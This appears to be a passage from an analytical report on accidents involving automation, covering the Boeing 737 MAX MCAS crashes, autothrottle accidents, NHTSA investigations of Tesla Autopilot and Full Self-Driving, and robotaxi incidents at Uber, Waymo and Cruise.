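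Investigators disagreed about how much of the blame belonged to MCAS. The Ethiopian investigation bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022) gives a single probable cause, which is that repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by false sensor data, put the aircraft into a dive of 33,000 feet per minute (reproduced in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*). The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected to naming it alone, and wanted the report to include how the crew had handled the emergency (quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*). It also rejected the complaint that pilots had lacked information about MCAS, because Boeing had sent that information to every operator four months before the crash. French investigators published their own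 comments too, which Flightradar24 calls highly unusual.

The dispute shows that an investigation can establish the causes of a crash without settling how much each one contributed. Both sides accept that MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have, so the two crashes remain strong evidence that automation can create a new kind of accident. Without MCAS, a faulty vane would still have set off false stall warnings, but it would not have moved the tail.

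The 737 MAX crashes also show how one fault can affect a whole fleet. Every MAX had the same software, and two unrelated sensor problems set off the same failure in aircraft of two airlines within five months. Of the three flights known to have had the failure, two crashed. Pilots recovered far more often when airspeed probes froze, probably because the computers then stopped acting, whereas MCAS kept pushing the nose down against the crew's efforts.

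Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for 20 months. According to Boeing, the revised MCAS acts only if both vanes agree and only once for each false reading, and pilots can always override it with the control column. These changes remove the conditions that led to the two crashes. Boeing could have included them in the original design, since the aircraft already had a second vane.

On the MAX itself, automation has so far caused more fatal crashes than it has prevented. By Boeing's count, the MAX has had 0.27 accidents per million departures that both destroyed the aircraft and killed someone, compared with 0.08 for earlier 737s. The MAX's rate comes entirely from the two MCAS crashes and implies about 7.4 million departures. Earlier 737s would have had about 0.6 such accidents over that many departures, so even if the rest of the MAX's new design had prevented all of them, it would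 not have offset the two that MCAS caused. Most of the MAX's departures came after the fix, and its rate will keep falling as long as it has no further fatal crashes.

### Autothrottles that were not holding speed

An autothrottle adjusts engine power to hold a speed the crew has chosen. On 6 July 2013 the crew of Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, were too high as they approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that started a climb toward the higher altitude set in the system. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that combination of modes, the autothrottle left the levers at idle and stopped controlling the speed.

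The crew of Asiana Flight 214 didn't notice in time that their speed had fallen more than 30 knots below the target, and the tail struck the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. US investigators blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but also cited the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing and Asiana had explained it to pilots.

This was mode confusion, in which people believe the automation is in one state when it is in another. Pilots without an autothrottle have also let their speed fall too far on approach, but they would have known that they had to set the power themselves, so this particular mistake depended on the automation. The investigators recommended better training and asked Boeing to develop a change that would help keep its large aircraft from getting too slow in any phase of flight.

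Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had a similar accident near Amsterdam in February 2009, but its autothrottle acted on bad data. A faulty radio altimeter on the Boeing 737 indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the autothrottle cut the power to idle as it would for a landing. It did not use the second altimeter, which was working. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine of the 135 people on board died. In the MAX crashes nearly ten years later, the automation also acted on a single faulty sensor while a good one was available.

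The two autothrottle accidents together killed fewer than 3 per cent of the people on board, while everyone died on Air France 447 and in both MAX crashes. Crews struggled with automation in all five accidents, so that alone does not determine how severe an accident is. Both autothrottle accidents happened at low speed just short of a runway, and many people can survive such a crash. The other three aircraft hit the sea or the ground out of control.

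### What reviews of many accidents can add

These five crashes killed an average of 117 people, more than three times Boeing's average for fatal jet accidents in the last decade. This is not strong evidence that accidents involving automation are worse, because these crashes became well-known examples partly due to their high death tolls. Every collection of investigated accidents has a similar bias. If crews recover from a failure 99 times and crash once, the crash gets a full investigation, while the recoveries may get only a brief entry in a maintenance log. BEA noted that even when pilots file a report, it does not always show how serious the event was.

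Valerie Gawron's 2019 review of automation in aviation lists 26 accidents and incidents that involved it. In the 2024 dispute over what counts as an automation failure, one critic sorted them by what went wrong. Some cases had more than one problem, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Problem | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| **How people were affected** | |
| They had lost track of what was happening | 58% |
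| They had trouble operating the automation | 36% |
| They did not understand what it was doing | 27% |
| **What contributed** | |
| Complex logic that behaved unexpectedly or unsuitably | 61% |
| Selecting the wrong mode or disconnecting the system by accident | 38% |
| Wrong inputs to the automation | 8% |

The MAX crashes are the most notorious accidents, but they are not typical. They started with wrong inputs, which appear in only about two of the 26 cases. In most cases, the automation's complex behaviour surprised people. This fits Casner and colleagues' finding that airline pilots keep their hand-flying skills better than their ability to follow and diagnose what is happening.

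The critic used the list to argue that experienced professionals have the same trouble when automation fails as people in experiments do. The list supports that, but it includes only cases in which automation played a part, so it cannot show how often automation fails, how often crews recover, or whether these accidents were worse than others.

A 2013 review by the FAA and the airline industry studied how pilots manage an aircraft's flight path, using accident and incident reports, voluntary reports from pilots, and observations of more than 9,000 ordinary flights. The review found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and still get confused about its modes. It also found that pilots frequently deal with problems before they become dangerous, and that the aviation system depends on them to do so. Accident reports contain almost nothing about those successes, so someone who reads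 only accident reports will overestimate how often automation causes trouble, and may also overestimate how often pilots fail to deal with it.

### Loss of control and the severity claim

Complete accident counts avoid much of this bias, because they include every fatal accident of a given type, whether or not automation was involved. The category that matters most here is loss of control in flight, in which the crew can no longer keep the aircraft on its intended path. It is the deadliest category in Boeing's figures for 2016–2025:

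| | Fatal accidents | Deaths on board | Deaths per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | 6 | 428 | 71 |
| All other categories | 25 | 687 | 27 |

Loss of control accounts for 19 per cent of the fatal accidents and 38 per cent of the deaths, but the categories do not separate accidents that automation caused from those it failed to prevent. Boeing even puts the two MAX crashes in different categories, Lion Air's under loss of control and Ethiopian's under system failure, although the same software was at fault in both. With the Ethiopian crash included, loss of control would account for seven accidents and 585 deaths, more than half the total. Without either MAX crash, it would account for five accidents and 239 deaths, or 48 per accident, the same as the average for all fatal jet accidents in 1959–2015.

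If both MAX crashes count as loss of control, they alone raise the average number of deaths in such accidents from 48 to about 84. They also raise the average for all fatal accidents in the decade from about 27 to 36. This is evidence that automation makes accidents worse, but it comes from one defect in one type of aircraft.

Automation has also prevented loss-of-control accidents. Airbus reports a 91 per cent reduction in fatal accidents of this type for fourth-generation jets, which have flight envelope protection. That figure covers the whole life of each generation, so it should include Air France 447. In the last ten years, fourth-generation jets had no fatal loss-of-control accidents, while the third generation had 0.06 per million flights.

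The fourth generation's lack of fatal losses of control is unlikely to be luck, though its clean record on flying into terrain could be. Fourth-generation jets made well over 100 million flights in the decade. At the third generation's rate, even 100 million flights would result in about six fatal losses of control, and the chance of having none would be about one in 400. Flight envelope protection probably does not explain the whole difference, because the third generation includes older aircraft and freighters. Loss of control is usually deadlier than other accidents, so preventing it makes accidents less severe on average as well as less frequent.

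Six more accidents with 48 deaths each would have killed about 290 people, so as a rough estimate, flight envelope protection may have saved at least that many lives in the decade, if it deserves most of the credit. The MCAS crashes killed 346. One badly designed system on one model may have offset much or all of a decade's benefit from a good system on thousands of other aircraft. Boeing has since corrected MCAS, and flight envelope protection continues to prevent accidents, so over a longer period the balance should favour automation unless an equally deadly defect appears.

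## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: crash reports and federal investigations

NHTSA has examined hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance. Air accident investigators usually reconstruct one crash at a time, but NHTSA more often compares many crashes of the same product to see whether they share a defect. Its Tesla investigations are the most detailed public evidence of how supervised automation fails on ordinary roads.

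### What the systems do and what the driver must do

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, where vehicles enter and leave only by ramps. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla now labels "Supervised", also changes lanes, turns at intersections and responds to traffic lights and stop signs.

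Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both Level 2 systems, so the person at the wheel is legally and technically the driver. Tesla tells drivers using Autosteer to keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene when necessary. Drivers using FSD must pay full attention at all times and remain responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

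### How crash reports reach the regulator

Since 2021, a federal order, the Standing General Order, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For Level 2 systems, the order mainly covers serious crashes, such as those where someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies have had one to five days to report a crash after learning of it (Carrier Management, 2025). NHTSA revised the requirements in April 2025.

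A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile network, but usually only when an airbag or similar device has fired. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. A car with no signal or a broken antenna can't send any data. Most other manufacturers rely on customers to report crashes, so Tesla probably learns of a larger share of its crashes, and comparing manufacturers by their number of reports is unfair to it. NHTSA accepts this, but doesn't think it fully explains why Tesla has so many more reports.

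Tesla has also reported crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because many of Tesla's reports had arrived several months or more after the crash (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed it. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for missed crashes, and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company had blamed on a drunk driver.

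The order does not ask for mileage, so the reports cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Individual reports are also often hard to interpret because Tesla regularly redacts the details as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, note the same problem in records of deaths that became public in November.

A report that the system was on also does not establish whether it caused the crash. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened an inquiry (TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*, 2026). The NTSB then found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal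 Crash, NTSB Says*).

### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using Autosteer. In June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the more technical second stage of a defect investigation.

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. For 446 crashes up to August 2022 they used onboard video, data recorders and vehicle logs. For the other 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's own descriptions, with video and logs for some. They set aside 489 crashes because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash did not fit the inquiry, as with 75 crashes under a test version of FSD. The other 467 fell into three types, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding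 EA22002* (2024):

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | 0 |
| The driver accidentally switched off the steering but not the cruise control | 111 | 0 |

Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes, and in most of these the driver had time to react. An attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds before in 19 of those 59. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car covers about 155 metres in five seconds. Most drivers on the Volvo test track avoided the obstacle with only about three seconds to react.

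In 82 per cent of the 135 Tesla crashes with enough data, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had nevertheless passed Tesla's checks on their attention. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, for example, a Model Y hit the side of a truck that was turning across a highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

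This is strong evidence that the drivers who crashed had stopped supervising, but drivers who looked up and braked in time do not appear in the reports. NHTSA did not apply the same analysis to crashes in cars without Autopilot, where distracted drivers also hit visible objects, so the figures do not show how much of the inattention Autopilot caused.

The accidental overrides are easier to blame on the design. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, and a driver who did not notice could let the car drift off the road. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. The Asiana crew at San Francisco had made a similar mistake with their autothrottle.

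NHTSA also tested other companies' systems and compared their designs, though not their crash rates, with Autopilot's. When a driver adjusted the steering in the other cars, the assistance paused and then resumed by itself. Autopilot resisted the driver and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that does a great deal, and criticised the name "Autopilot" for inviting too much trust. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the NHTSA report that closed the case, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

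The NTSB had reached similar conclusions years earlier. In May 2016 a Model S on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that he had relied too heavily on the system. It recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find a better way to check drivers' attention than sensing force on the steering wheel. In March 2018 a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone. The NTSB again faulted the way Tesla monitored drivers. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, and the crash in Warrenton closely resembled the one in Williston seven years before.

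### The recall of December 2023

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autosteer. It conceded that the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances, but added that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the case. The remedy was a software update, which Tesla sent to the cars over the air. It had five parts:

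1. Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With that setting, an accidental override also cancelled the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
2. Away from highways, the car checked more strictly that the driver was attentive when it approached traffic lights and stop signs.
3. The car also checked more closely in the moments after the driver switched Autopilot on.
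4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
5. The warnings were larger and higher on the screen in two of the models.

NHTSA closed the case in April 2024 and opened another the same day to find out whether the update worked (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had already found 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars, none with a reported injury. The first part of the remedy was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could reverse it, even while driving. NHTSA's test centre covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update (NHTSA, *Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024).

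Twenty crashes in four and a half months is between four and five a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of those types, or about 18 a month. The drop is not a reliable measure of the update's effect, because the count of 20 was preliminary, Tesla was still sending out the update during those months, and some of its reports arrived late. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison.

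By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The query into the remedy apparently remained open in early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, so FSD depends entirely on cameras. It therefore needs to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver in time. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24-031, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

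NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the number of crashes had grown to nine in the preliminary stage, still with one death. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system either did not recognise common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

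People crash in glare and fog too, but a driver dazzled by the sun knows it and can slow down. These cars kept going without warning the driver that visibility had become too poor for the system. A request to take over just before impact also leaves the driver no time to act.

Tesla's handling of the fatal crash suggests how long such a defect can take to become known. Tesla reported the crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an improved detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the new system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Tesla also said limits in its data kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

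On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26-002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, and added six incidents for review. NHTSA will examine both the original and the updated detection systems. This stage typically takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so a decision would come by about September 2027. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall (Marquette 2026, *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*). By early December there was no sign that the cars had been recalled or the case closed.

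### Red lights and opposing lanes

In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD after NHTSA's tests found that it did not follow traffic laws well enough (Fortune, 2023). Tesla knew of no deaths or injuries and planned to fix the problem with a software update. Raj Rajkumar, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that an update could fix everything.

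In October 2025 NHTSA opened another case, PE25-012, on the same kind of failure. It covers about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Most incidents were of two types:

- **Red lights.** In six crashes, a Tesla on FSD drove into an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured someone. In at least some of them, the car had first come to a complete stop.
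- **Wrong lanes.** Drivers complained that FSD had crossed double yellow lines, turned into oncoming lanes or tried to enter a road past wrong-way signs, sometimes with little notice.

In these cases FSD did something the driver had no reason to expect, whereas in the frontal Autopilot crashes the system failed to act and the driver had several seconds to notice. A driver waiting at a red light may be watching the road as instructed and still not brake in time when the car sets off. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD's sudden manoeuvres make supervision impossible.

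Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, a small example of a fleet-wide fault. Human drivers run red lights for many reasons, such as haste or a glance at a phone, but cars with identical software can misread the same signal in the same way. Identical software also makes a fault easier to correct, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has dealt with the problem at Joppa.

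By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Standing General Order and four media reports. It asked Tesla for many more details, including the miles driven with FSD on and off (NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025)). In January 2026 Tesla told NHTSA that a keyword search had turned up a large number of records, mostly unrelated to traffic violations, and that it still had 8,313 to check by hand. Tesla expected to analyse ten relevant incidents a week, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). If one record in 20 showed a real violation, analysing those incidents would take about 42 weeks.

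This case also seems to be still open, and new reports keep arriving. In September, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was engaged. In October, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

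### Who was to blame: the Benavides verdict

NHTSA's investigators call the frontal crashes both avoidable and the result of foreseeable misuse, which leaves open how much of the blame belongs to the driver and how much to Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida had to divide the blame for a 2019 crash in Key Largo. A Model S on Autopilot had run past the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle while the driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her companion.

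The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's part of the damages was about $243 million, made up of $200 million in punitive damages and a third of the $129 million in compensation. AutoGuide's *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD* calls the result a $329 million verdict against Tesla, but that sum is the total damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

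The verdict applies a legal standard to one crash, and the jury's percentages don't measure causes. Still, jurors who had heard both sides held a distracted driver mainly responsible and also found the product defective. A researcher counting the harm done by automation would also have trouble dividing responsibility between driver and system, because this crash needed both an inattentive driver and a system that let him be inattentive.

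### Tesla's claim to be safer than human drivers

Tesla defends Autopilot mainly with crash statistics. When it recalled Autosteer in 2023, it argued that customers were "far safer" with the choice to use Autopilot. In the fourth quarter of 2022, it had recorded one crash for every 4.85 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.4 million miles without it, according to EV inFocus. On those figures, crashes per mile were about 3.5 times as frequent without Autopilot.

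Both figures come from Teslas, so the cars are similar, but the roads differ because drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways. By Cicchino's figures, other roads have about 3.2 times as many crashes per mile as interstates. If drivers used Autopilot only on interstates and drove manually only on other roads, the difference in roads would account for nearly all of the advantage Tesla reports for Autopilot. A more realistic split might put 80 per cent of Autopilot miles and 20 per cent of manual miles on interstates, in which case roads would explain a factor of about 1.9. The remaining factor of 1.8 could reflect a real benefit, or it could reflect when and how people choose to use the system. Tesla mainly counts crashes in which an airbag deploys, and the difference between roads may not be the same for those crashes.

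The claims for FSD are larger. After Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, its finance chief reportedly called a car on FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, showed a chart with 85 per cent fewer crashes. A Reuters investigation in May 2026 disputed the method. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took up its criticisms in a letter to NHTSA that June, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They raised four objections:

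1. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but counted other people's if a vehicle had to be towed away, which happens in many milder crashes too.
2. It compared its cars with all cars on US roads, which are older on average and lack modern safety features.
3. It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
4. It relied on automatic data from the cars, so a crash that destroyed the transmitter might go uncounted.

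The first two could produce a large error. Suppose that crashes in which a car is towed are twice as common as crashes in which an airbag deploys, and that new cars crash a third less often than the average car. A fleet of new cars that gained nothing from FSD would then appear to have 67 per cent fewer crashes (1 − ½ × ⅔). Compared with that fleet, cars that a chart showed to have 85 per cent fewer crashes would really have about 55 per cent fewer. Both assumptions are invented, but they show that FSD could be beneficial even if Tesla's figure is badly inflated.

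The five-second window probably matters less. Among the accidental Autopilot overrides that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 of 55 crashes happened within five seconds, so a window of that length would have missed at most about a fifth of them. Drivers who take over from FSD because it has made a mistake may crash later than that, and nobody has published those times. Tesla also acknowledges in its safety report that poor reception and damage to a car can affect which events it captures, and NHTSA had already found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not flagged.

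Reuters also interviewed former Tesla workers who had labelled video from the cars. They described a car hitting a concrete wall and others nearly hitting children. These accounts confirm that such failures occur, but the workers saw only a selection of clips, so their impressions are no better a guide to how often they happen than Tesla's statistics.

The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, crash severity, road type and the data behind any public safety claim. NHTSA has described the Standing General Order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. The order has worked that way, since it led to the visibility case. But because it isn't meant for comparison, Tesla can publish a crash rate that nobody outside the company can check, while outsiders can check Waymo's.

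### The missing denominators

For each question about Tesla's systems, the public record gives a count of failures but not the amount of driving in which they could have happened:

| Question | Known count | Missing exposure |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a car on Autopilot hit something that an attentive driver would have seen? | 211 crashes | Miles on Autopilot, by type of road |
| Did the recall work? | 20 crashes in updated cars by April 2024 | Miles on Autopilot with and without the update |
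| How often does FSD fail in poor visibility? | 9 crashes, and 6 more incidents under review | Miles on FSD in glare, fog or dust |
| How often does FSD break traffic laws? | 58 incidents when the case opened | Traffic lights and lane markings that cars on FSD passed |

Without the right-hand column, we can't tell whether Autopilot does more harm than good. The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. At the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving kills that many in about 1.2 billion miles. The two million recalled cars would have covered that distance if each had driven fewer than 600 miles on Autopilot, a short distance for a car kept for several years. But the comparison favors Autopilot, because highways are less deadly per mile than other roads and the 14 deaths are only those NHTSA could confirm in one type of crash. The review included 29 fatal crashes,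 some of which investigators could not assess. The death count therefore supports neither the claim that Autopilot does more harm than good nor Tesla's claim of a large benefit. The studies of insurance claims and police reports from other manufacturers' cars could not settle the question for partial automation in general.

The evidence on severity is a little better. About 6 per cent of the frontal crashes were fatal, compared with none of the 256 in which the car lost grip or the driver switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA attributes this to cars hitting obstacles at close to full speed when neither the system nor the driver reacts. This is how automation is said to make accidents worse, and these crashes probably are worse than those of drivers who brake late.

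It is hard to say how much worse Autopilot's crashes are, because Tesla learns mainly of crashes in which an airbag deployed. If airbags deployed in 18 per cent of Autopilot's frontal crashes, as in police-reported crashes generally, the 211 frontal crashes would represent about 1,170, of which about 1.1 per cent would be fatal. In the PARTS data, 1 per cent of rear-end crashes by cars without emergency braking caused a death or serious injury, so fewer than 1 per cent were fatal. Autopilot's frontal crashes would still be deadlier, but many of them happened at highway speed, and some involved crossing trucks or pedestrians. A proper test would compare them with crashes of manually driven Teslas on the same roads, filtered in the same way.

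We don't need to know the crash rate to show that automation introduces new kinds of failure. The best-documented case is the Mountain View crash, in which the NTSB found that Autopilot's own steering had put the car on its path into the barrier. Accidental overrides cause another failure that could not happen in an ordinary car: the automatic steering silently stops while the cruise control keeps the speed up. Most of the red-light incidents are less certain because they are drivers' complaints that NHTSA has yet to verify, but human error does not easily explain why several cars made errors at the same intersection in Maryland.

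## Robotaxi incidents and recalls: new kinds of failure

Tesla expects its drivers to catch the car's mistakes, but nobody in a robotaxi can do that. Waymo's low crash rates don't count dangerous mistakes that don't end in a crash, and they exclude freeways, where Waymo had its worst problems in 2026. Investigation reports, recall filings and company statements fill some of these gaps.

### Errors an attentive driver would hardly make

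On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system and put an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Smart Cities Dive summarises what the software did in the last seconds, and the NTSB adds the final step:

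1. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 40 mph (64 km/h) the car would have been about 100 metres away.
2. The software kept changing its label for her, between vehicle, pedestrian and "other". It had no provision for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, so it did not predict her path.
3. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, about 21 metres away.
4. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to keep the car from reacting to false alarms. That used up nearly all the remaining time.

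Stopping from 40 mph takes about 23 metres of hard braking. Without the pause, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but at less than 20 km/h, a speed at which most pedestrians survive a collision.

The operator did not brake in time either. Tempe police found that she had been watching a television show, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian In Fatal Crash*. She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, so this was not the slow loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described. METRO Magazine reports that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving, and the NTSB blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The factory system might not have saved Herzberg, since pedestrian braking prevented only about a tenth of such crashes in the PARTS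 data. But without it, Uber was relying on its own software and the operator, and both failed.

Human drivers also kill people who cross roads at night, but the error in this case was new. A human driver who had watched Herzberg for five seconds would have known what she was.

Waymo's trouble with school buses was also a familiar offence with a new cause. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed and then drove on. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes a feature that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With that release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's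 way and move off to clear the road. The feature had not caused this before, so the fault lay in how it interacted with the new prediction method.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. The Austin school district counted 19 violations, and The Robot Report describes one in which a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. People also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo considered how often they do so before deciding on a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes its updated software does better than human drivers. The recall filing gives no rates for the software or for human drivers, so nobody outside Waymo can check this claim.

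Driving into flood water is the least novel of these failures, because people often do it too and drown. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The incidents at freeway closures were more serious. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car had started "freaking out" near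 the merge.

Waymo updated the software in June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were deliberately holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too.

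A second recall that month followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the Waymo had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would have remembered that the officer was there.

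On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA. The investigation has not yet shown whether the car was going too fast for a school street. But children running out from behind parked cars are a familiar danger for human drivers too, so this crash is weaker evidence of a new kind of failure than a robotaxi driving through a row of cones.

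### Stops that create a hazard

Engineers usually design automated cars to stop somewhere safe when something goes wrong. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car following that design injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of the car, which was operated by Cruise. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

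According to Cruise's recall filing, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. After a side impact, moving out of traffic is usually sensible. A driver who had just seen a person go under the car would have kept it still. The first driver, who fled, caused some of the harm, and the initial impact with the Cruise car caused some, but the dragging came entirely from a manoeuvre meant to improve safety.

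The company estimated that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 21 crashes involving serious injury or death per 100 million miles. The fault would have added one to ten collisions over the same distance, or about 5 to 50 per cent of the human rate. At the upper end, it would have cancelled about half the benefit of a system that otherwise prevented every serious crash. But the estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single crash, and the company had reason to choose a low one.

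Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty because its first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Most of what the public knows about Waymo's failures also comes from the company, although police citations and passengers' videos provide some check.

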